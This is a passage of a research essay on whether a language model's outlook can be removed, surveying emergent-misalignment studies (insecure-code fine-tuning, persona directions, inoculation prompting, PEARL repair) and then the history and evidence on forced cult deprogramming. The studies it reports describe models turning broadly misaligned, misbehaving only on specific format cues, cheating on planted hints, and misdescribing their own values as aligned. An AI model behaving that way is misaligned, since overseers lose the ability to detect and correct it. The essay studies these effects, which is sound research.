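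The opposing argument is that developers tend to notice only other countries' lines. DeepSeek has to obey Chinese law, which requires models to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes Perplexity's work as fitting a model to its users' values instead. American models have national leanings too. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features present in one model but not another. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which could switch censorship on and off. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B they found one for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. A developer who takes replacement answers from an American model may therefore bring in some of its American leaning, though these findings don't show that the two leanings are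 equally strong or harmful.

Tests for political bias can themselves be partisan. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) treats anti-American sentiment as a bias alongside Chinese propaganda, and draws partly on a report by a US congressional committee. It defends its categories as based on documented state narratives. That is reasonable for propaganda, but the test could also count sound criticism of American policy against a model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, and ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests about the claims critical of China, compared with 70% for benign claims. According to the paper, this suggests that the model has no filter specific to China. That is a fair interpretation, but a fully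 even-handed model would comply equally with both kinds of request.

Developers can manage much of the dispute by separating facts from contested judgements. On the killings in 1989, a model should say what the evidence supports, even if a government objects. On Taiwan's status, which is contested, a model can accurately say that Taiwan governs itself, that Beijing claims it, and that most states do not formally recognise it, without ruling on who is right. It should also be able to explain Beijing's position in terms its supporters would accept. A developer who scores every appearance of the official line as a failure would train that ability away.

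## Can a general outlook be removed, as opposed to a set of claims?

Training a model on slanted answers about economics also changed its answers about criminal justice and culture, as the previous section described. An outlook may therefore be more than a set of claims. The model might have something like a character that shapes its answers even on subjects its fine-tuning never covered. If so, a developer might be able to remove the character without listing every claim it leads to. The best evidence for this comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general.

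### Bad code and bad character

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

To measure this, another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, or how well it fits human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Rates from different studies are therefore hard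 to compare.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for flawed code, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. The second is more informative because the models learned to write exactly the same code as in the main experiment, but the new requests changed what that code implied about the assistant writing it.

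Later tests somewhat weaken the evidence from this control. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the teaching examples still write insecure code about as often as the others, and a prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brings out some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues measured 7.1% misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions imitated the teaching requests, but only 0.3% in GPT-4o. In Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the teaching examples did slightly more harm than the plain insecure code, though both rates were low. The apparent intention behind the code clearly matters in some models, but a benign intention doesn't make the training harmless.

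### The persona account

A persona is a character, with its own attitudes and manner, that a model can adopt when it answers. During pretraining, a model learns to continue texts by and about all sorts of people, including liars and villains. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. On the persona account, an answer with a hidden security flaw fits a careless or malicious assistant better than a competent one. Fine-tuning on thousands of such answers therefore strengthens a bad character that the model could already play, whose attitudes concern much more than code.

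Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that fits this account and called it the "toxic persona". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was wrong. When the researchers repaired misaligned models, the feature's activity tracked the models' misalignment scores.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters, and weakened those for refusal and for being an assistant. Turning up one such feature in an otherwise well-behaved Gemma 3 model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Turning up randomly chosen features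 had almost no such effect. The documents that most activated these features included stories about villains and domination.

It is less clear why training should strengthen a general character when a narrow habit of writing bad code would also fit the examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how step size changed during training to look for a narrower solution. None of the variations clearly reduced broad misalignment without worsening the fit to the training data. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open.

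### Removing the persona's directions

Nadaf's July 2026 study is the most direct test of whether a few directions in a model's activations carry the outlook. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

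Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields, including code and sports, and kept the four strongest directions in each. The sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would. The directions for writing style overlapped with only about 18% of the shared persona directions. The model therefore had a common way of representing a reckless speaker, whatever the topic.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at three layers, much as Tam removed a single partisan direction. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the persona directions removed throughout training, the rate was 0.0% and the answers were more coherent. Removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

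Nadaf also ran the opposite experiment, adding the persona directions to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. As the strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The persona directions can therefore produce the misconduct by themselves, and fine-tuning on bad advice did not produce it without them.

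Blocking the same directions in the weight updates barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Nadaf infers that the model expresses the persona through one set of directions in its activations, but that fine-tuning installs it through weight changes mostly outside those directions. The two experiments trained different parts of the model, so the comparison is imperfect. But a developer who has found the directions that express an outlook in the activations evidently can't assume that those are the ones to edit in the weights.

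### What removal achieved after training

Nadaf succeeded by preventing the outlook from forming, but the owner of the council model has a finished model. Results were much worse when the model was already misaligned. Removing the persona directions while it wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, with a margin of error from about 17% to 52%, and left the weights unchanged.

Three attempts to edit the weights of a finished model failed:

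- Nadaf tried to remove the bad disposition while sparing the model's ability to portray a bad character. The ability fell more than the disposition.
- Subtracting the persona's share of the weight change had no useful effect. That share was only 0.3% of the whole change.
- Removing the persona directions from the matrices that write into the activations looked better at first. But adding the persona back at the usual strength restored the misconduct, and about 97% of the persona's representation had formed again inside the space that the edit had cleared.

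The last test is a good way to check claims that an outlook has been removed, because it measures how easily the outlook comes back rather than how often the model shows it. However, the three failures are weak evidence that removal is impossible, because all three attempts edited weights in roughly the same set of directions, which overlaps with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. Nadaf found another set of weight directions in which the harmful updates were about a hundred times more concentrated, but did not try editing those after training.

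The successful prevention method also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. Losing that ability is not itself a problem, but Nadaf could not tell whether the method had removed the bad disposition or the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. In a related experiment, Nadaf kept fine-tuning from changing the more concentrated weight directions. This reduced a measure of broad misalignment, but the model's score for portraying a capable villain on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When the same restriction was applied to random directions, that score was 9.56.

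This drawback could be serious for the council model. If the directions that produce conspiracist reasoning are also needed to interpret it, removing them could leave the model unable to explain the theory to a believer's worried relative.

Small differences in method can reverse the effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a persona direction from finished Qwen models and cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, which fits Nadaf's partial result. But when they pushed a model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. This is probably because they subtracted a fixed amount, whereas Nadaf set the persona's component to zero. Training can compensate for a fixed subtraction by strengthening the persona, and the persona stays stronger after the subtraction stops.

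### Repair by further training

More ordinary methods of repair seem to take surprisingly little training. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's researchers realigned a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. It took them no more than 35 steps, using either secure code or correct health advice. Health advice repaired a model misaligned by code, which is remarkable and fits the idea of a shared character. But the researchers themselves suggested that repair with data from another field mainly suppresses the misalignment.

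Steering a single feature can also reduce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for claims about being an assistant in a misaligned Llama model, and its misalignment rate fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. Weakening a feature for megalomaniac declarations lowered a Gemma 2 model's rate to close to 1%, whichever of three kinds of bad advice it had been trained on. Weakening the features that caused the most misalignment did not always work best, and models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair. Like other steering, this suppresses the persona without removing it.

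Epifano asked which training data causes the misalignment. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal numbers of ordinary chats and bad medical answers, then either deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions after each kind of training.

| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
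|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers hardly helped. The test was a little weaker than it sounds, because Epifano kept the number of training steps the same. The model saw the remaining texts more often, so the number of bad answers it saw fell by only about a third. Even so, the result counts against filtering, because a model can still learn a character from whatever bad examples are left.

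Corrections don't have to match the original errors. Epifano also took a model that was already misaligned and trained it briefly on correct medical answers. Its misalignment rate ended 12.5 percentage points lower than after the same amount of training on general chat, and correct answers to new medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original ones. The owner of the council model may therefore be able to change the attitude behind the theory without finding and refuting every claim in it.

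### Was the quick repair an illusion?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that these repairs are as quick or lasting as they look. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and keep it aligned through the second round of risky training.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once they control for length, and that both misalignment and its repair depend on superficial features of the data.

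Their experiment supports part of this conclusion. It shows convincingly that the immunity came from the mismatch in length, and any study of realignment should now check for the same problem. It is weaker evidence about the speed of repair in other studies because, as Nadaf points out, Rao and colleagues had generated the long answers for their own realignment training. Epifano matched the number of examples, training steps and tokens, and corrections still worked clearly better than general chat. So brief training can repair a model's conduct, but there is no good evidence that the repair protects it against the next batch of bad examples.

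He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tried to build a repair that lasts. They reasoned that ordinary training shows a model only answers that are good from the first word, so the model is never trained to recover from a bad start. Their method, PEARL, collects bad answers from the misaligned model, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue. It rewards continuations that turn back towards good conduct, as well as good answers written from the beginning.

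In one test, the researchers trained models to cheat by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Training on honest answers reduced this to 5.9%, PEARL to 2.0%, and gradient ascent only to 44.7%. On a smaller Qwen model, gradient ascent reduced the rate to 0.6%, but the model then got almost every question with a hint wrong.

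PEARL's advantage was greatest for models with broad misalignment from insecure code, where no single cue identifies the conduct to correct. These models were considerably harder to misalign again than models repaired by standard training. On the small Qwen model, however, ordinary training on honest answers held up better against a large amount of renewed training in cheating. PEARL is still the most promising repair method here for an outlook, because a conspiracist's reasoning also builds up over the course of an answer. The council model could practise stopping after "the newspaper denies it, which means" and finishing the sentence sensibly. That would teach the model to abandon conspiratorial reasoning partway through, though the underlying pattern of reasoning might remain.

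### Misconduct that returns on a cue

A repaired model may behave well only on questions that don't resemble its original training. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment and found this problem with all three.

The first remedy was to dilute the insecure code with harmless data. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The questions were still about ordinary subjects, and only the requested format resembled the training data.

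Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with harmless recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The second remedy, further training on good conversations after the insecure code, worked much better. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, and the Python prompt raised the rate to only 0.41%. That is much lower than with dilution, but still too high to count as removal. The remedy may work less well in more complicated uses. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that in a realistic training pipeline, safety training on chats eliminated misconduct in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tasks where the model acted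 as an agent.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during the bad training that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. If the prompt is "You are a malicious, evil assistant", insecure code gives no new evidence about the model's usual character. The developer leaves the instruction out at test time. Jose and Stastny used a version of this method when they told a model that cheating on programming tasks was acceptable.

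Inoculation usually prevented misconduct when the standard questions were asked without a special prompt. However, GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code became misaligned again when prompted to be truth-seeking, which didn't happen with models trained on secure code. Another dataset contained 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as that his favourite composer was Wagner. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as the training examples. Inoculation largely prevented this, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some of the models, even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the Hitler persona.

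Inoculation worked better when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself. With the original prompt, 11.6% of its answers were then misaligned, instead of 21.6%. Inoculation also worked better for another model when the training data included written reasoning. These differences may partly explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues reported reductions of 75 to 90% in training at Anthropic, where the model learned from its own answers and reasoned before answering.

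The owner of the council model should therefore test it with prompts that imitate the format and vocabulary of the old articles but are about subjects the articles never covered. The owner of a real model may not know which texts produced the outlook, and so can't know which cues to try.

### Is there one persona to remove?

Removal may be less simple than the persona account implies, because misaligned models don't always behave like one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad examples, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

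Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned system 96 to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always picked the aligned one, though they also behaved harmfully. The model trained on insecure code recognised its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its most harmful ones only 14%. A developer who asked a model like this about its values would get a reassuring but wrong answer.

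Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o normally gave an answer at one end of the scale 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, so much of the change came from fine-tuning itself. The characters also became less consistent between runs. Four models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so that test would not have revealed the damage.

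If Costa and Vicente are right, removing the bad character would only partly repair the council model. The model may also have lost the ability to distinguish a moderate sceptic of the press from a committed conspiracist, and removing the character wouldn't restore that ability.

### Knowledge and conduct need different methods

Most unlearning methods were built to remove knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested whether the same approach works on toxic language and found that it mostly doesn't. An objective modelled on RMU, which scrambles activations on a topic, reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%.

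Abusive language can be about any topic, so Atil and colleagues looked for toxicity itself. At each of nine layers they trained a classifier to find the direction *vᵢ* that best separates toxic from harmless text. They then trained the model to minimise

Σ (*hᵢ* · *vᵢ*)², with the sum running over the nine layers,

where *hᵢ* is the activation at layer *i* for a toxic text. The sum is zero when none of the activations has a component in the toxic direction. A second term kept activations on ordinary text close to the original, as in RMU. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24% in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

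Each layer needed its own direction because the toxic direction often differed considerably between layers. A single direction would have missed much of the target. Nadaf's persona directions also had a separate version for each layer.

These reductions are modest, and abusive language is much simpler than a worldview. But the distinction matters for the council model, which has both false claims and a habit of treating denials as confessions. It isn't obvious how a method for deleting facts would change that habit, and changing the model's conduct may leave the false claims intact.

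### A character or a web of claims?

An outlook carried by a few directions is easier to find and weaken than a web of claims, because nobody has to list thousands of beliefs and their supports. Correct answers on one subject can also improve the model's behavior on others. In the one model tested, Nadaf's method almost completely prevented fine-tuning from instilling a bad character. The method would suit the customer who fine-tunes the repaired council model on an old newspaper archive, but only if someone has already identified the conspiracist directions.

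Removing a character that is already there has proved much harder. The same directions seem to help a model portray and understand such characters, and the weights responsible for the outlook are hard to locate. A character can also return from a partial set of beliefs. In the Hitler experiment, 90 biographical answers were enough for the model to infer who was speaking and adopt much worse attitudes than the answers expressed. If a developer removed the council model's conspiracist character but left its claims about fronts and secret debts, the model could infer the character again from those claims in later training.

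Researchers could test whether a worldview works like a persona. They could give the council model the same articles twice, attributed once to a convinced conspiracist and once to a careful reporter, and look for directions that recur across articles on the press, banks and medicine. Then they could remove those directions and ask the model about vaccine trials and about the council. If its answers no longer showed distrust of the trials but still described the council as controlling the editors, researchers would need to treat its outlook and its claims separately.

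## What happened when people were forced to give up their beliefs?

People tried to remove whole worldviews by force long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, parents in the United States and elsewhere hired strangers to seize their adult children, shut them in a room and argue with them until they gave up a new religion. Practitioners called this deprogramming. It had almost ended in North America by the late 1990s, after a series of lawsuits, and researchers never agreed on what it had achieved. Parents and deprogrammers called the groups cults, but most sociologists prefer "new religious movements" because "cult" condemns a group without describing it.

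### Ted Patrick and his method

In 1971, Ted Patrick was Governor Ronald Reagan's representative for community relations in California. His teenage son and his nephew met missionaries from the Children of God, a fundamentalist Christian sect, and came home disoriented. According to Patrick's memoir, as retold in *Deprogramming* (Shupe, 2005), he went to one of the sect's meetings and felt a strong pull to give up his reason and free will. Within a week, 52 families complained to him that the sect had affected their children in the same way. He concluded that it was "programming" its recruits, left his job that autumn and began to deprogram people full-time. His imitators included private investigators, used-car salesmen, psychologists and convicted felons.

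Parents usually hired the deprogrammers. A typical convert had joined at about 20, and many had dropped out of college and broken off contact with their families. The deprogrammers grabbed the convert, often in the street, and drove to a motel room, a cabin or a family house where someone guarded the door. Then they argued with the convert for days, sometimes weeks. One of Patrick's associates, Sylvia Buford, divided the process into five stages. The team first discredited the group's leader, then pointed out contradictions between what the leader preached and what the group did. In the third stage the convert began to doubt. In the fourth the convert started to complain about the group, and by the fifth talked about it much as the deprogrammers did.

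In *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, Kent and Szimhart (2002) argue that sociologists made deprogramming sound more brutal than it usually was. Szimhart had a stake in the question because he had worked as a deprogrammer, but the two offer some evidence. In the only academic study of a deprogramming they knew of, a psychologist found brief coercion at the start and none in the next five days. A manual that recommended hunger, forced nudity and sex with captives was a forgery, probably by Scientologists, though the American Civil Liberties Union took it for genuine. But Carol Giambalvo, who worked for an anti-cult organisation and thought deprogramming had freed many people, also described beatings, handcuffs and rape in a minority of cases. Nobody kept count, so the size of that minority is unknown.

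### The argument for using force

Deprogrammers believed that a cult's techniques had closed the convert's mind to criticism, and that only a similar barrage of facts and argument could open it again. Many expected the convert to suddenly "snap" out of it. They believed they were restoring a freedom that the cult had taken away.

Parents had reasons to be frightened. Some groups recruited through front organisations and gradually cut members off from the outside world. In 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass murder and suicide in Guyana.

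The law professor Richard Delgado used the theory to argue that freedom of religion can't protect a conversion brought about by brainwashing, because freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought. He thought a court should be able to confine a convert for 30 days of deprogramming, after a hearing that the convert did not attend. Anthony replied in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* that Delgado's view had no scholarly consensus behind it. He said Delgado had relied on a small minority of researchers, popular books, magazine exposés and often unsworn testimony, and had almost entirely ignored the social science journals. Most specialists thought that converts had their own motives for joining.

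Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly granted temporary conservatorships, which gave parents legal control over an adult child. One foundation in Arizona used them to extract more than 70 people in just over a year. In 1977, a California appeal court threw out a set of these orders, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Some deprogrammers later told juries that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm, and this defence occasionally worked. Szimhart was acquitted in Idaho after a failed deprogramming.

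The argument for force is weak because it requires a way to tell a programmed mind from one that has reached an unusual conclusion, and deprogrammers had no such test. If a captive insisted that she had joined freely, they could treat her insistence as a symptom, which made the theory of programming as hard to disprove as any conspiracy theory. They could also apply it to any conviction that parents disliked. In 1980, Patrick's team seized Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old teacher in San Francisco whose "cult" was a set of left-wing campaigns, including one against the death penalty. They gagged her and kept her handcuffed to a bed for two weeks, but her politics did not change.

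### How many people left their groups

Deprogrammers put their success rate at 75 to 85%. The higher figure came from Galen Kelly, a private investigator who later abducted a woman he mistook for his target.

Outside estimates are lower. The psychologist Michael Langone, who worked for an organisation critical of cults, printed a questionnaire in its newspaper in 1982. About 1,500 parents of cult members received the paper and 94 replied. They reported 62 forced deprogrammings, which took eight and a half days on average. In 39 cases (63%) the convert left the group. The other 23 went back, though six of them later left on their own. Langone recognised that parents who had been through a lawsuit were probably more likely to reply. He did not survey the converts themselves.

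The sociologist David Bromley used press reports and internal documents to trace nearly 400 attempts to deprogram members of the Unification Church. He also found a success rate of about 60%. His figure didn't depend on parents who chose to write in, so the agreement between the two studies makes 60% a reasonable estimate. But it only measures whether people left the group, not what they believed a year later.

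How long someone had been a member seems to have mattered. According to Shupe, most of Bromley's successes involved people who had only just joined or were already leaving. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, interviewed and tested 50 people who had contacted them about deprogramming. They compared members who feared deprogramming, members who had gone back after it, former members who had left because of it, and former members who had left without it. The groups differed significantly in how long they had belonged and how strongly they had resisted deprogramming. None of the 50 showed mental illness in the legal sense, which counts against the claim that converts were unfit to make their own decisions. But the participants were not a random sample, because they had chosen to contact the researchers.

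In Langone's figures, converts who had left their groups had spent 28 months in them on average, while those still inside had spent 82. This doesn't show that deprogramming fails on long-standing members, because part of the gap arises simply from members who stay adding more months. Kent and Szimhart do think, however, that quick interventions worked less well on long-standing members.

### How many would have left anyway?

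These success rates mean little unless we know how many similar members leave without being abducted. The best evidence comes from the sociologist Eileen Barker, who obtained a full list of the Unification Church's British members and independent funding to study them. She also followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend one of its residential workshops near London in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the study, reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. By those figures, about 60% of those who joined had left, the same percentage that deprogrammers achieved by force.

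The match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different lengths of time. If 60% of members leave over two years at a steady rate, just under 1% leave in a given week. A deprogramming lasted little more than a week, so it clearly got many people out sooner than they would have left on their own. Whether it reduced the number who stayed for years is much less certain.

Suppose deprogrammers seize 100 new members, 60 of whom would have left within two years anyway, and get 60 of the 100 to leave. If they succeed equally often with both kinds of member, they get out 24 of the 40 who would have stayed, which is a large effect. If they succeed only with the 60 who would have left anyway, they only made those people leave sooner. Bromley's finding that successes clustered among new and already wavering members suggests a result nearer the second case. But many targets had belonged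 for longer than Barker's recruits, and members who have stayed a few years are probably less likely to leave on their own, so this comparison may somewhat understate the effect of deprogramming. A better comparison would follow similar members whose parents did not intervene, and none of these studies did that.

A study of 104 potential recruits in the United States also found high turnover, with results very similar to Barker's. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, reports that more than 57,000 people had joined the Children of God over 25 years, but the group had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period.

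Langone drew a different lesson from Barker's figures. He thought it remarkable that a short workshop could turn 4% of its guests into full-time members, when only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward, and those people then went home to their jobs. That is a fair point about how well the church recruited, but it doesn't support the claim that members were unable to leave.

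### What happened when it failed

Some captives pretended to recant to end the ordeal, waited until the guards relaxed and then ran back to the group. Others resisted openly. Barker found that people often returned more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Many groups had taught their members to expect persecution, and being abducted confirmed that expectation. One mother told Langone that her son's group had treated him as a hero for resisting. Even so, only seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought that deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have.

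The case that ended forced deprogramming in the United States began in January 1991. Jason Scott, aged 18, belonged to a Pentecostal church that his mother had left. She hired a deprogrammer named Rick Ross, who had already persuaded her two younger sons to leave the church. Three of Ross's associates wrestled Scott to the ground, handcuffed him, taped his mouth and drove him to a beach cottage with nylon straps across the windows. Scott testified that Ross ridiculed his beliefs, his pastor and his girlfriend for five days. After the fourth day, Scott began faking tears and remorse. Ross suggested a celebratory dinner with the family, and at the restaurant Scott slipped away and called the police.

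A criminal jury acquitted Ross, while two of the associates pleaded guilty to coercion. In 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.5 million against Ross and $1 million against the Cult Awareness Network, the main American anti-cult organisation. The network was liable because one of its contacts had referred Scott's mother to Ross. It went bankrupt, and a Scientologist lawyer bought its name and telephone number. Scott later settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services.

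Nobody seriously disputes what happened in the cottage, but the verdict is less clear-cut as evidence than it looks. A Scientologist lawyer represented Scott. Shupe, who describes the case as the end of the network, had testified for Scott as an expert. Kent and Szimhart maintain that the contact was acting privately, and point out that the network's board had barred its staff from involuntary deprogramming in 1988. An appeal court nevertheless upheld the award by two votes to one.

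There were earlier convictions too. A court sentenced Patrick to a year in prison for conspiracy, kidnapping and false imprisonment after his team abducted a 26-year-old waitress in 1980. Kelly also went to prison. In Britain, a committee member of the anti-cult group FAIR was convicted in 1987 of kidnapping and injuring a Scientologist.

### Did the distress come from the group or from the deprogramming?

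Many former members described months of confusion, shame and nightmares, and said that the group had brainwashed them. Deprogrammers took this as proof of what cults do. The sociologist Trudy Solomon suspected that deprogrammers had caused some of these reactions, because former members' hostility to their old group depended on how much contact they had with the anti-cult movement. James Lewis and Stuart Wright reported similar patterns. Richardson went further and suggested that a successful deprogramming simply means the captive has accepted the story that they were brainwashed. *Deprogramming The New Exorcism*, a sociology article from the 1970s, had already noted that people who learned this negative account of their past were especially likely to become anti-cult activists.

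The clearest evidence comes from Wright's interviews with 45 people who had left three well-known groups without deprogramming. Two thirds said they were wiser for the experience, 9% felt duped or brainwashed, and 7% felt angry. He recruited them through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities, which may have missed the people who were doing worst.

A survey of more than 400 former members of 48 groups, by the journalists Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, seems to contradict this. Those who had been deprogrammed said they needed 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported fewer than half as many lasting effects. Many parents took this as scientific proof that deprogramming was good for their children. But the survey covered only people who had left, so it missed everyone who went back to a group after a failed deprogramming. The deprogrammed group may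 also have had more help afterwards, since their families had been willing to pay for an intervention.

Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, object that sociologists went from doubting some former members to dismissing them all. In two court cases between former and current members, they found that the former members had mostly told the truth while current members often lied. Two cases can't show how reliable former members are in general, but they do refute a blanket rule against believing them.

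The British sociologist James Beckford interviewed former Unification Church members who had left without deprogramming. They also described shame, guilt, listlessness and frightening dreams, often for six months or more, so deprogramming can't have caused all the suffering. But former members do seem to have learned from deprogramming to use the word "brainwashed" to explain their distress. Barker once watched four former members tell an audience of worried relatives that they had joined out of enthusiasm and left when they lost interest. A woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this."

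### Prisoners in China and Korea

The idea of brainwashing dates from the early 1950s, when Chinese communists tried to convert prisoners through confinement, confession and constant group pressure. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed people after their release. Lifton called the process thought reform, and Schein called it coercive persuasion.

According to Richardson, Lifton and Schein found that the methods mostly produced compliance. Prisoners did and said what their captors wanted, but even in the short term the methods rarely achieved more than that. Richardson, a determined critic of brainwashing theory, also complains that the studies are too small to prove much. Lifton had 40 subjects and described only 11 in detail, and Schein's original work used 15 American civilians. Neither man thought the techniques turned people into robots, and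 Lifton later rejected the use of his work in lawsuits against cults.

If these findings are right, they are a problem for deprogrammers, because captors seldom changed prisoners' beliefs for good, even with complete control over their lives. It is hard to see how a religious group could do so with friendly weekends and long lectures, or how deprogrammers could do so with a week in a motel room. Deprogrammers may have had one advantage, though. A freed prisoner went home to people who thought the captors' ideology was nonsense, whereas a deprogrammed convert went home to a family who agreed with the deprogrammers, and often to a rehabilitation centre as well. What happened after the confinement may have mattered as much as the confinement itself.

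### Letting people walk out

During the 1980s, lawsuits and ethical doubts pushed many practitioners towards what they called exit counselling. The important change was that the member could end the conversation at any time. The counsellor first spends two days or more with the family, explaining the group's teachings and methods of influence, and should go ahead only if there are signs of harm. The family then asks the member to talk with the counsellor, usually over three or four days and often with a former member of the same group present. The counsellor supplies information that the group has withheld and encourages the member to voice doubts. In 2002 this typically cost $500 to $750 per counsellor per day.

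The two methods were not always easy to tell apart. Some families did not tell the member about the meeting in advance, and some early sessions took place in remote cabins that were hard to leave. Prominent counsellors later adopted a code of ethics that barred them from working with anyone who used unlawful restraint.

There is very little evidence on results. One exit counsellor estimated his own success rate at 75 to 80%. In a small study that mixed exit counselling with deprogramming, 10 of 15 interventions succeeded. Kent and Szimhart think the voluntary approach works, but they admit that scholars don't know which conditions make an intervention succeed, and they call for systematic research. That research would have to account for selection, because a member who agrees to spend three days discussing the group's faults may already be thinking of leaving. Research on state programmes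 for extremists would also have to account for selection.

Bromley found that deprogrammers who gave up force often did just as well with Unification Church members as those who used it. When they failed, they also did less damage to the family.

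## Do deradicalization programmes change beliefs or only behaviour?

Most studies of deprogramming counted it as successful if the convert left the group. That measure is too crude for violent extremists, because a person can give up violence and keep every belief that justified it. Researchers therefore distinguish disengagement (giving up extremist activity) from deradicalization (giving up extremist beliefs). Governments and charities run programmes that aim at one or both, inside and outside prisons, for people such as jihadists and neo-Nazis.

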